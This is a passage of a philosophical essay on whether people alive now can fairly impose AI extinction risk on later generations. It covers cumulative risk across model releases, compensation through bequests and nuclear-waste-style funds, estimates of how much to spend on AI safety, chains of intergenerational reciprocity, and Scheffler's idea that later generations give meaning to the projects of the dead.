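|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
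| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

If people accept a 2% risk of extinction with each release, extinction is more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over those 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that every release adds an independent 2% risk, which may be wrong. The whole danger may depend on one unknown fact, such as whether systems of a certain kind turn hostile when they become powerful enough. If so, the total might stay near 2% however many models companies release. But the risk could also grow with each more capable model, in which case the table is too optimistic. The objection doesn't apply to Aaronson's original bargain, which he described as a single trade, but it is a serious problem for a company or regulator that judges models one at a time and keeps no running total.

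Risk also accumulates across generations. If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this one, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would fall below half within four centuries. At the highest upper bound on the natural extinction rate, the chance of survival would take about 9,700 years to fall to half.

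## Can later people be compensated in advance for the risk?

Carla, who cannot drive, benefited more from other people's driving once they paid for her taxis. If developers cannot make AI perfectly safe, perhaps people alive today could compensate Dora in a similar way, by leaving her enough to make the remaining risk worth bearing.

Hazard pay, damages and prevention are three ways of spending money on a risk, and they are easy to confuse. A company with a new aeroplane can give its test pilot hazard pay, which is extra pay that he keeps even if he lands safely. It can promise his family damages, which it owes only if he crashes. It can also fit a safer engine, which is prevention. Only hazard pay and damages are compensation, because they give something to people who bear the risk or suffer the harm, while prevention makes the risk smaller. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should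 Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, economists can put a price on hazard pay by observing how much more people earn for work such as flying new planes or servicing nuclear reactors.

### Machines in place of oil

Economists have studied compensation between generations mostly through oil and minerals, which cannot be replaced once used. Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, modelled an economy that makes a single product from labour, machines and a limited stock of minerals. If the economy runs efficiently and invests exactly what it earns from the minerals, consumption per person stays constant. A country that earns $10 billion from its oil in a year, after extraction costs, would invest that $10 billion in machines and buildings for its successors. Howarth, who thinks future generations are entitled to a share in the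 benefits of the environment, similarly concludes that the living must either conserve resources or take concrete steps to compensate for their loss.

Later people may not want what the living leave them. In *Intergenerational justice in energy policy*, the political philosopher Brian Barry argues that the living owe later people opportunities, not satisfaction, because the living cannot be responsible for how much pleasure those opportunities bring. He argues that if burning oil reduces what later people can produce, better technology and more capital should make up the difference.

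AI developers could claim that they easily meet this standard, because a technology that invents medicines and materials would add more to later people's productive potential than most things a country could buy with oil money. But in Hartwick's model the machines keep working after the minerals run out, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy both the machines and the people who would have used them. People alive today also already owe later generations some of what they will leave them. If a new factory makes up for the oil they burned, it cannot also count as compensation for the danger from AI.

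### Why a distant harm costs less to compensate

Advance compensation looks cheap because invested money grows. At a return of 5% a year, someone who expects to owe a victim $1 million in twenty years needs to set aside about $377,000 today. Economists often apply the same arithmetic, called discounting, to the harm itself, so that a death in twenty years counts for less than a death now.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit agrees that compensating people for later harms costs less now, but argues that this is a reason for less concern only if someone actually pays. His example is a policy that causes genetic deformities. Providing for a child who will be born deformed in twenty years costs less now than providing for one born next year, but the later deformity is just as bad. If nobody will pay, or if nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost is irrelevant.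 Parfit later developed his case against discounting with the economist Tyler Cowen.

Parfit also considers the argument that people may care more about their own children than about remote descendants. He allows that this may justify giving their children some priority, but not when the harms to others are grave. For example, a government that expected its nuclear tests to kill several people could not excuse itself by moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that a benefit or harm should not count for less merely because it comes later. He suspects that they have overlooked people's special reasons to care about those close to them, the argument Parfit tried to limit.

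In *Nuclear waste as a socio-technical problem*, Hansson (2023) calculates that at a discount rate of only 0.5% a year, one death today counts as worse than ten billion deaths in 4,620 years. He adds that discounting a life requires converting a present life into present money, present money into future money, and future money into a future life. Investors routinely make the second conversion over periods of thirty years. Over thousands of years it is guesswork, because nobody knows whether people will then have interest rates, or even money. Hansson trusts the last conversion least, because societies have changed their minds so much about what life and health are worth.

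### What a nuclear waste fund pays for

Sweden and the United States have collected money from nuclear companies for waste that will outlast those companies. Their experience shows how advance payment can work and how it can stall.

Swedish reactor owners pay a fee on each unit of electricity they deliver. In 2025 the fee ranged from 5.6 to 10 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*. The owner of Barsebäck, which no longer produces electricity, paid 370 million kronor for the year. Owners also pledge guarantees for fees they have not yet paid, in case a company fails before paying them. The fund that receives the fees held 82.9 billion kronor at the end of 2024. SKB, the company that will bury the waste, puts the remaining costs from 2027 onwards at 151 billion kronor in *Funding*, so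 future fees and investment returns have to cover a large part of those costs.

The American fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, roughly a ninth of the average Swedish fee at 2026 exchange rates. It brought in about $750 million a year until May 2014, when a court ordered the government to stop collecting it, as Power Magazine's *DOE Suspends $750M Annual Nuclear Waste Fee* reported. The government had abandoned its plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the states and companies paying the fee had sued. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives a balance of $51.4 billion in September 2025. The fund earned $1.9 billion that year, while the waste programme spent $22 million. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and most of the spent fuel remains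 at the power plants.

The government had promised to start taking the fuel by 1998, and its delay has been expensive without helping later people. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, report that in 2024 it expected to owe another $37.6–44.5 billion for breaking its contracts. Taxpayers fund these damages, which go to the companies storing the fuel. Under the contract for new reactors, the government need not take any fuel until about 70 years after a typical reactor starts up, when most of the people who signed the contract will be dead. If it misses that deadline too, it owes at most $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and perhaps nothing if Congress's inaction caused the delay.

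These funds pay almost entirely for prevention, such as canisters, tunnels, research and inspections. The Swedish National Debt Office's list of uses includes no payments to people whom the waste might injure. A fund could in principle pay to clean a polluted well or rehouse a village, but it could not bring back anyone who died. Victims would also be hard to identify, since a cancer caused by a leaking canister looks like any other cancer. According to the dates in Power Technology's *Sweden backs nuclear expansion plan* (2026), Swedish planners expect to spend money on waste from proposed new reactors until 2159, but the danger from spent fuel lasts for many thousands of years after that.

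### How large must the bequest be?

Suppose the living leave later people a bequest *B*, and also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cost those people a loss *L*. If the bequest survives only when no catastrophe occurs, later people can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*B* and lose *pL*. On average they are no worse off if

(1 − *p*)*B* ≥ *pL*, or *B* ≥ *pL* / (1 − *p*).

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was *p* = 5%. At that value, the bequest must be at least 1/19 of the loss, or 5.26 units for a loss of 100 units.

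Some of the bequest might survive, such as books, seed stores or a cure that village doctors can make. If a share *s* of it survives, later people also receive *sB* in a catastrophe, and the condition becomes

*B* ≥ *pL* / (1 − *p* + *ps*).

| Share that survives | Smallest bequest | Later people's position without a catastrophe | Their position after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | +5.26 | −100 |
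| Half | 5.13 | +5.13 | −97.4 |
| All | 5.00 | +5.00 | −95 |

Every row satisfies the formula, yet the people who suffer the catastrophe always lose almost everything, and only the people it spares end up ahead. To compensate the victims in full, the living would have to leave 100 units that all survive, or 200 units of which half survive.

Fire insurance avoids this problem by spreading the loss. If a hundred households each pay 5 units and five of their houses burn down, the pool can pay each of the five victims the full 100 units. An AI catastrophe would hit every household at once, so nobody would be left to pay into the pool.

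A defender of the bequest can say that it was hazard pay. A test pilot who crashes has still received extra pay for the risk, and people do not usually think the company cheated him, even though most of the money went to pilots who landed. This is a good reply if the compensation arrives early enough. Dora, who was born in 2200, will have had thirty years of benefit from the bequest if an AI system fails in 2230, but almost none if it fails in 2201. However, the pilot also agreed to his wages and could have asked for more, whereas Dora had no say in what the living left her.

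A bequest that only lets later people break even also gives them less than the fair share that Hansson's final rule requires. If the living expect to gain 20 units after paying for the bequest, and fairness means equal gains, the bequest must be worth 26.3 units, five times the minimum.

### Losses without a price

All of this assumes that someone can estimate *L*. American agencies make such estimates for ordinary dangers. In 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million, a figure Shulman and Thornley use. It means people will pay about $1,180 on average to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, not that anyone would accept $11.8 million in exchange for their life.

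With that figure and a 5% risk, the formula gives a bequest of about $620,000 for each later person. For 330 million Americans, the total is about $205 trillion, more than six years of the country's output. Even this is probably too little, because the price comes from risks hundreds of times smaller than 5%, and people tend to demand much more for each extra unit of risk as the danger grows. Many people would not accept any sum in exchange for certain death, and then no value of *B* satisfies the formula.

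Extinction poses a problem that a larger bequest cannot solve. Anyone killed before the bequest arrives gets nothing from it, and nobody is left to collect damages. The bequest can still benefit people if the catastrophe never comes, but it cannot compensate those who die in one.

A lasting bad political order could leave its subjects healthy and well fed, and by Barry's standard of productive potential they might count as more than fully compensated. But it is unclear how much material wealth would make up for having no say in their government. Barry's broader claim that the living owe later people opportunities gives a better answer if those opportunities include the power to govern themselves. In that case, wealth could not make up for everything a catastrophe takes away.

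### Sharing the profits from AI

Several proposals would spread the wealth that AI creates. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposes taxing large companies and privately held land to finance a public fund that would pay every adult American a share.

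These plans could make the exchange fairer among the living, especially for people who own no shares in AI companies, but they do less for Dora. A windfall exists only if AI succeeds, so it falls entirely under the (1 − *p*)*B* term of the formula, and the fund would have little to pay out after a collapse. The payments would also go to whoever is alive when the profits arrive, and if those people spend the money as it comes, nothing will be left in 2200. A fund that paid out only its returns after inflation would preserve its capital for Dora, but each generation of voters would have to resist spending it.

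### How much should prevention cost?

If no bequest can make up for extinction, the alternative is to make extinction less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what share of its income a society should spend on this. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per head.

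In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. In the central case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

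| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count a little | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little.

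The weakest part of Jones's analysis is the assumption about how much spending reduces risk. He has no data on this and tries almost every level of effectiveness, from useless to very high. His result is best read as the conditional claim that people who care only about themselves should spend a great deal if spending works even moderately well.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by pricing specific measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that together these measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go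 to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately rely on present people. If governments gave overwhelming weight to everyone who might ever live, they would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote them out. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much, and voters could accept it. They also want governments to fund some things that mainly help the distant future, to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them. One example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild, which counts in the bequest formula as a gift that survives.

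This is sensible political advice, but it protects Dora only by luck. At a 7% discount rate, her life in 2200 counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of a life in 2026, and even at 3% it counts for about a 170th. Governments following the same method would do almost nothing about a danger that threatened people in 2200 but nobody sooner.

The two estimates also differ greatly on AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, about $1 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended at least 1% of American output, more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley added up projects that could start now, while Jones assumed that further spending would keep improving safety at a steady rate. It is unknown whether researchers could usefully spend even a tenth of his figure.

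Actual spending looks small compared with either number. Shulman and Thornley call the US National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants for AI safety research in 2023 a promising step. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Developers' budgets are harder to compare because companies often measure safety work in staff or computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible within a year.

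### Does safety spending count as payment?

Even if a developer spent 15.8% of its income on safety, this would reduce the risk it imposes on later people but would not compensate them for the risk that remains. Similarly, a factory owner who fits a filter that halves the pollution reaching Ben's garden harms him less than before, but she gives him nothing in return for the pollution he still breathes in.

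Safety spending that reduces a risk the spender created is also one of the precautions that a fair exchange already requires. It lowers *p*, and so lowers the compensation that later people could claim, but it does not compensate them for the risk that remains. In Jones's central case, two thirds of the original danger remains after people spend nearly a sixth of their income on reducing it.

Spending on dangers that the spender did not create is different, because it gives later people a benefit that could count towards a bequest. Most of Shulman and Thornley's programme concerns pandemics. If AI developers paid for vaccines and early-warning systems, they would protect later people from a threat that AI had not caused. This protection would also earn credit under the neutrality criterion.

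Some safety research falls between the two. A reliable way to control powerful AI would reduce a danger that developers are creating, but it would also let people in 2200 use the technology safely for their own purposes. The knowledge seems to count as a benefit once the danger is under control, much as a factory's filter would be a gift to Ben if it could also clean his drinking water.

If governments fund AI safety from general taxation, taxpayers may be paying to reduce a risk that other people impose on them. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on the chips that developers use to train AI. This would resemble the Swedish fee on nuclear electricity, because those who profit from the activity would pay while they still had the income. Parliaments could also copy the Swedish guarantees, since an AI company may go bankrupt long before its systems do any harm.

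Jones's figures give a rough idea of how much more people would spend if they counted later people's interests. The 15.8% is what they would spend purely to save themselves, so none of it is for Dora's sake. If they also counted future people equal in number to those now alive, and valued each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a typical adult, they would spend 29.5% and reduce the risk from 0.67% to 0.56%. They would therefore spend an extra 13.7% of their society's income every year for ten years, for about one chance in 900 of preventing the catastrophe.

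## Can a chain of generations replace direct exchange?

Dora cannot repay the people who spent money on her safety before she was born. Some philosophers think she could discharge her debt by doing as much for the people born after her. They call this indirect reciprocity, where A benefits B and B discharges the debt by benefiting C. A woman who pays for her son's education because her parents paid for hers reasons this way. If whole generations can discharge their debts this way, the living may already owe something to later people.

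### Three directions of repayment

Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, compares three versions of the idea.

| Model | Who owes whom | Why | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | The living owe the next generation | The previous generation gave them something | At least as much as they received |
| Ascending | Workers owe the retired | The retired supported the old people before them | At least as much as the retired gave |
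| Double | Grown children owe their parents' generation | That generation raised and educated them | More if it spent more on them |

In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) divides the descending model into two maxims. One explains why the living owe anything, and the other sets how much they owe. He counts technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment as capital, along with machines and buildings. A generation that inherits 100 units of this capital must hand on at least 100.

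The ascending model fits pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's retired people. Double reciprocity is a direct exchange between two overlapping generations. Parents pay for schools, and their grown children later pay for pensions. Of the three models, only the descending one requires anyone to give to later people. It reaches Dora indirectly, because Anna's generation owes the next one, which owes the one after that.

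### Why a selfish cohort might keep paying

In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (2025), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that a chain of generations could hold even if everyone in it were selfish. He starts with people who would otherwise have to work until they died. They could store food for their old age, but it might rot or be stolen, so they do better by giving their surplus to younger people in return for a claim on what those people produce later. By his figures, people in rich countries give up about 20% of their earnings while they work and then live for about 18 years without working.

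Suppose each cohort works for one period and is retired for the next. Workers give up 10 units to support the retired, and the same support will be worth 16 units to them when they retire. Heath's argument then has four steps.

1. The workers would like to keep the 10 units, and the retired cannot force them to pay.
2. The workers will soon be old themselves, and they will depend on a younger cohort that knows what they did.
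3. If they refuse to pay, the younger cohort will expect the scheme to collapse and will refuse too. The workers would save 10 and lose 16.
4. They therefore pay. The younger cohort faces the same choice in its turn and pays for the same reason.

The scheme must have no known end. Reglitz (2016), in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, sets out the fuller argument that Heath published in 2013 and explains why. A cohort that knew it was the last would pay and get nothing, so it would refuse. The cohort before it would foresee this and refuse as well, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end does less damage, as Heath had already noted in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997). If the workers believe there is a probability *p* that no cohort will follow them, they still gain by paying as long as

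(1 − *p*) × 16 ≥ 10,

which holds for any *p* up to 37.5%.

Like Gauthier, Heath relies on the overlap between generations. He concludes that the "circumstances of justice", the conditions in which people can gain by cooperating but can also refuse, hold between the living and all future generations.

Pensions move goods from the young to the old, but Dora needs a transfer in the other direction. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel 2003) links the two in an economic model where middle-aged people decide how much to spend on the old and how much to invest in something that benefits only later people, such as a clean environment. Selfish people would invest nothing if that were their only decision. But suppose younger people will support them in old age only if they have made the investment. With the figures above, they gain 6 from the pension scheme, so they would spend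 up to 6 on later people to avoid losing it. Rangel finds that how long the benefits take to arrive makes no difference. In principle, then, selfish workers might protect Dora as readily as they would pay for schools.

This explains how selfish people could keep such a rule, but not why they would choose it. A rule requiring everyone to spend 6 on a useless monument would be just as stable, and so would a rule that nobody has to spend anything. Selfish people also won't sacrifice more than they gain from pensions. If AI developers could earn 50 by endangering Dora, the loss of 6 would not stop them, and people who expect to be rich in old age may not need a public pension. Rangel also shows that making support for the old compulsory can reduce voluntary investment in later people, because the young can no longer threaten to withhold that support.

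Reglitz doubts that even the pension scheme is stable, because workers may find a better way to save, or each cohort may be smaller than the last, leaving fewer and fewer workers to support each retired person. Reglitz also quotes Brian Barry's remark that schemes of this kind are "no more than truces". *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár 2024) uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how cooperation can break down. In 1997, Heath gave the real example of some Canadian baby boomers who wanted to leave their public pension plan. They had paid in so little, he argued, that they expected younger workers to refuse the huge transfer needed to support them.

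His deeper objection is that, on Heath's account, future people have a claim to more than a minimally decent life only if they are useful to the living. That seems the wrong reason for leaving Dora a safe world, and she would have no such claim if the living found a way to do without successors.

### Shared projects and concern for a third party

The philosopher Anja Karnein relies less on self-interest. *Justice Across Generations* (Gentile and Sacconi, 2026) describes her view that earlier and later generations take part in one cooperative project, each contributing to shared goals. For example, the doctors who give the first vaccines against a disease may never meet those who treat its last patient, but both help eradicate it.

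A first generation can be a partner in such a project even though it has received nothing, because it contributes to a goal rather than repaying a gift. AI developers who risked the whole project would also fail their past and future partners. But Dora never agreed to join and may have other goals. Reglitz considers a similar suggestion, that later people do their part by maintaining what earlier people began. He replies that demanding this of later people in exchange for not destroying their climate would be unreasonable.

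Christie Hartley, whose work Gentile and Sacconi also discuss, accepts that people who never coexist cannot literally work together. She bases the duty to future generations on what fellow citizens owe one another. Citizens are jointly committed to a community of free and equal people that they expect their heirs to inherit, and they would betray that commitment by ruining the community for them. This protects Dora without any exchange with her, though the reciprocity is between people alive now.

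The chapter *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* combines the debt to earlier generations with concern for whoever receives the repayment. It draws partly on care ethics, which starts from the ways people depend on one another. The reciprocity is asymmetrical because the benefit goes to someone who had no part in the original gift. This helps explain why a debt to A should be repaid to C rather than with a monument to A, a question the descending model leaves open. But if concern for C is a good enough reason to protect C, the debt to A may be unnecessary. A defender could answer that the debt makes protecting C a duty, whereas concern alone might make it only a kindness.

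### Gifts, first generations and defaults

People don't ask for what they inherit from earlier generations, and an unrequested gift doesn't usually create a debt. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He thought that a man who had enjoyed listening could still refuse to take his turn, since he had never agreed to the scheme.

Gosseries considers the reply that someone who takes an inheritance and passes nothing on is like a passenger who rides a train without a ticket, taking advantage of the sacrifices of everyone who paid. But the passenger chose to board, and nobody chooses to be born. The comparison works better for people who actively use what they inherited. An AI company that trains its systems on centuries of writing and depends on public courts and power grids has less excuse for passing nothing on than someone who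 benefits without choosing to, like the man who happened to hear the loudspeakers.

Gosseries also asks whether reciprocity is what people care about. A woman born with several severe disabilities may give society less than it gives her. Many people think society still owes her care, and that how much it owes doesn't depend on what she contributes. If they are right about her, it is hard to see why Dora's claims should depend on an exchange.

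The first generation is a problem for the descending model because it received nothing and so owed nothing, even if it squandered most of the world's resources. The problem is not confined to the remote past, since Gosseries points out that every generation could count as a first generation with respect to whatever it invents. On this reasoning, the developers of the 2020s owe their successors no share in advanced AI, because nobody handed it down to them. But they did inherit the mathematics and electricity that made it possible, so the exemption cannot cover the whole value of the invention.

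A generation that defaults causes more trouble. If it inherits 100 units and hands on 40, the next generation is obliged to hand on only 40, and the loss becomes permanent without anyone else doing wrong. Gentile and Sacconi cite David Heyd's point that later generations can do nothing to correct the injustice. Each generation could be required to hand on what it should have received, but then innocent heirs would have to replace 60 units they never had.

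Rangel's model contains a milder remedy, in which defaulters lose their pensions and the workers who withhold those pensions do not count as defaulters. These workers still make the planned investment in later generations, so full cooperation can resume after one period. But they have to know who broke the rules. Rangel cites a result by the economist Venkataraman Bhaskar that cooperation can fail entirely in such a game if people can observe only the last few generations' conduct.

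### Harms that skip a generation

Suppose developers in the 2030s build an AI system that supplies cheap medicines for a century and then fails disastrously. The next generation benefits, so it has no reason to withhold the builders' pensions, and the builders are dead by the time the harm occurs. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) borrows Stephen Gardiner's term "time bombs" for such long-delayed harms and gives the example of carbon dioxide. The ocean will absorb most of today's emissions within centuries, but an appreciable quantity will stay in the air for thousands of years. Reglitz thinks that harms like climate change fall entirely outside Heath's framework, because those who suffer them cannot influence those who cause them.

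The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius illustrates a reply in *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999). A man has to decide whether to set aside £10,000 for a nephew whose life will not overlap with his own. If he doesn't, his daughter will save her money for her own old age instead of looking after him in his. Care would cost him more than £10,000, so he sets the money aside. The nephew can therefore punish him, in a sense, without meeting him. Similarly, people in 2060 might withhold pensions from reckless developers for fear that people in 2090 would otherwise withhold theirs.

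Later generations could also reward earlier ones for restraint. *The Climate-Pension Deal* (von Below, Dennig and Jaakkola, 2016) models a bargain in which transfers compensate people for having cut emissions, leaving every generation better off. Under a similar bargain for AI, a generation that had accepted slower and safer development might receive larger pensions.

Both schemes depend on the generations in between recognising the danger. They can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but a flaw in an AI system may stay hidden until the system fails. People in 2060 would not know whom to punish, and people in 2090 could hardly blame them. Even if people knew about the flaw, any one generation might prefer to keep using the medicines, which would end the threat against the builders.

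### From goods to dangers

The chain described so far passes on benefits. Heath stresses that the part of a pension system that connects generations does not pool risks. Pooling happens within a cohort, where people who die early subsidise those who live long. Extending the chain to dangers therefore needs a separate argument.

One way to extend fair exchange across generations would be to let each generation that bears a risk from its predecessors impose a similar one on its successors. If Anna gains 3 units by leaving Dora a loss of 1, and Dora may do the same to someone born later, Dora ends up with a net gain of 2, the same as each driver had.

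This restores the exchange only if each danger disappears in time for the next. Suppose each generation gains 3 by creating a lasting danger that imposes a loss of 1 on every later generation. The second generation then loses 1, the third loses 2, and so on, so the first ends up with 3, the fourth with nothing, and the fifth with a net loss of 1. The licence also gives Dora her turn only if she lives to take it, so a catastrophe that kills her takes away the permission she was supposed to get in return for the risk.

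The alternative is to let each generation pass on no more danger in total than it received. This limit is the counterpart of Gosseries's second maxim, which sets a minimum for goods. Inherited dangers that a generation fails to remove count towards the total, so a generation that removes none may not add any. Developers could add a risk from AI only if their generation reduced other dangers by as much, and on Ord's estimates the other dangers are too small for that. The limit also reverses the problem of the first generation, because it is strictest for those who invent a danger. People who inherited no AI risk may not pass any on without such an offset.

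Since nobody can measure such dangers exactly, a generation might ask for some leeway. Suppose each generation may pass on a tenth more risk than it received, starting from a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| Generation | Danger received | Danger passed on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| Second | 1.10% | 1.21% |
| Third | 1.21% | 1.33% |

All three generations passed on roughly what they received, yet the danger has grown by a third. After 25 generations it would be almost eleven times the original. A fixed ceiling of 1% would prevent this, but then the risk a generation may pass on would no longer depend on the risk it received. Reciprocity might still explain why people owe their successors safety, but some other principle would have to determine how much.

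### When one link can end the chain

Both versions of the chain fail if humanity goes extinct, whereas a poorer generation can carry on after an ordinary default. In Heath's version, people cooperate because the next generation could otherwise withhold their pensions, and extinction removes that threat. In the descending version, the living owe capital to their successors, but if there are no successors, nobody is deprived of what they were owed. Gosseries separates whether humanity should continue from how to treat later people fairly if it does, and he leaves the first question open. His models therefore can't explain why it would be wrong to end the chain, apart from the wrong done to those who are killed.

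A defender could add a rule that no generation may risk ending the chain, however much danger it inherited. The rule has some basis in reciprocity, because a generation that ends the chain passes on nothing of what it owes. But some risk of extinction is unavoidable, so the rule would have to permit a certain amount. The risks earlier generations took are a poor guide to how much, since the generation that built nuclear arsenals, for example, does not seem to have set an acceptable standard.

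If an AI catastrophe left survivors, the chain could continue from a much lower level, because people who inherited ruins would do their duty by handing on ruins. A lasting bad political order is an even harder case for the theory. Children born into it with no political freedom would not owe the next generation any. Under the descending model, only the generation that allowed the takeover would have done wrong, even though later generations kept the order going.

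## Do later generations repay earlier ones by continuing their projects?

If each generation settles its debt to earlier people by helping later ones, Dora helps people born after her, and Anna, who lived before her, gets nothing back. Some philosophers think Anna does get something when later people continue her projects. Suppose she spends her career working on a disease that doctors cure in 2210. Dora's contemporaries will have finished what Anna began, though they could have abandoned it. If that benefits Anna, people who never meet may still be able to exchange benefits.

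### An asteroid and a world without births

Scheffler (2012), who doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, uses the word in *The Afterlife* to mean other people living on after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would feel "profound dismay" without first weighing the joy the asteroid would end against the suffering it would end. Few would be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, so he concludes that things other than our own experiences must matter to us. People who value something generally want it to last, which is partly why they write wills.

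The news would also change how people spent their remaining years. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might well lose the motivation to continue. Scheffler thinks a project is vulnerable in this way if success may be a long way off, or if its value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons, and much political activism and construction for at least one. He is less sure about music and literature, which would still have an audience for a while.

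But the asteroid also kills everyone's children and friends, which might explain all the dismay. Scheffler's other case, which resembles P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, rules this out by supposing that humanity has become infertile. According to London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, he expects that people's lives would still lose much of their meaning. Nobody dies early in this case, so the thought that strangers will never be born must be what disturbs people. By contrast, we all carry on with our work knowing that everyone now alive will die. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that the arrival of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

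Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, uses Scheffler's term for this, the "afterlife conjecture". The word "conjecture" fits because Scheffler admits that nobody can check how people would react. He also describes only people who don't believe in a personal life after death. Some work would still be worth doing even if no one were born next century. A nurse, for example, would have the same reason to relieve a patient's pain tonight.

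Scheffler has since applied the idea to real dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. The New Statesman (2020) explains that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that we violate future people's rights, while duties to improve other people's lives tend to motivate weakly; far more people fail to give to life-saving charities than commit murder. Scheffler (2025) addresses this difficulty in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, arguing that we have many reasons of our own to care what happens to our successors. These reasons could reinforce a sense of obligation that may be too weak by itself to make enough people act.

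All this concerns what living people care about. A theory of repayment must also explain what later people do for earlier ones.

### Finishing the work or ruining it

The philosopher John O'Neill argued in 1993 that later generations can benefit or harm earlier ones. Writers on future generations had commonly assumed that only earlier people could affect later ones in this way. O'Neill reasoned that the success of a scientist's or artist's work depends partly on what others do with it after she dies. They can build on it, or ruin it and so make her efforts a failure. He concluded that we should leave behind people who can appreciate such work and add to it.

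Janna Thompson, a political philosopher, based a similar view on what she called lifetime-transcending interests, which are interests in things that happened before a person's birth or may happen after her death. A man may want his grandchildren to speak his language, or his town to keep the park he gave it. Thompson argued that people who think their successors should respect such wishes must accept similar duties to their own predecessors. For example, a man who expects the town to keep his park can't consistently sell one he inherited.

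Cormack builds a theory of "intergenerational mutuality" on this kind of dependence. We can continue or abandon the projects of the dead, and our descendants will have the same power over ours. He therefore treats relations between generations as a collective action problem, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted not to. In an invented example, each generation gives up 2 units to look after its predecessors' libraries and laboratories, and gains 5 if its successors look after its own. If all generations do their part, each has a net gain of 3. A generation gains the full 5 if it neglects its predecessors' work but its successors preserve what it leaves behind, and the dead can't punish it.

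Continuing earlier generations' projects counts as repayment for the risk from AI only if the dead can benefit, later people do something rather than merely exist, and what they give is comparable with the danger they bear.

### Can anything benefit the dead?

Anna will be dead when doctors finish the cure she worked on. On a view that goes back to Epicurus, nothing can be good or bad for someone who no longer exists. The philosopher George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the one who benefits or suffers is the person as they were when alive. Finishing the cure in 2210 makes it true that Anna's work in 2026 was going to succeed. This doesn't require the future to change the past. If a baby born in 2026 becomes president in 2080, it will be true that the midwife delivered a future president, though nothing about the birth will have changed.

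The reply shows how a later event could concern Anna, but not that the event is good for her. Scheffler's cases have the same limit. A woman who gives money to a hospital abroad may care a great deal about whether a stranger's child recovers, but the recovery probably doesn't make her own life go better. A benefit is more plausible when someone has given years to a project, because its failure would mean that she had spent much of her life in vain. Benefits after death therefore seem most plausible for people with large, unfinished projects, including many AI developers.

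A defender could avoid the puzzle by saying that Anna benefits while she is alive, because she works with more energy when she expects somebody to carry on. But that benefit comes from her belief that successors will come, and Dora didn't give her that belief. Anna's working life would have felt exactly the same if an asteroid had struck without warning thirty days after her death and left no successors. Dora provides only the more disputed benefit, the one Anna receives after death.

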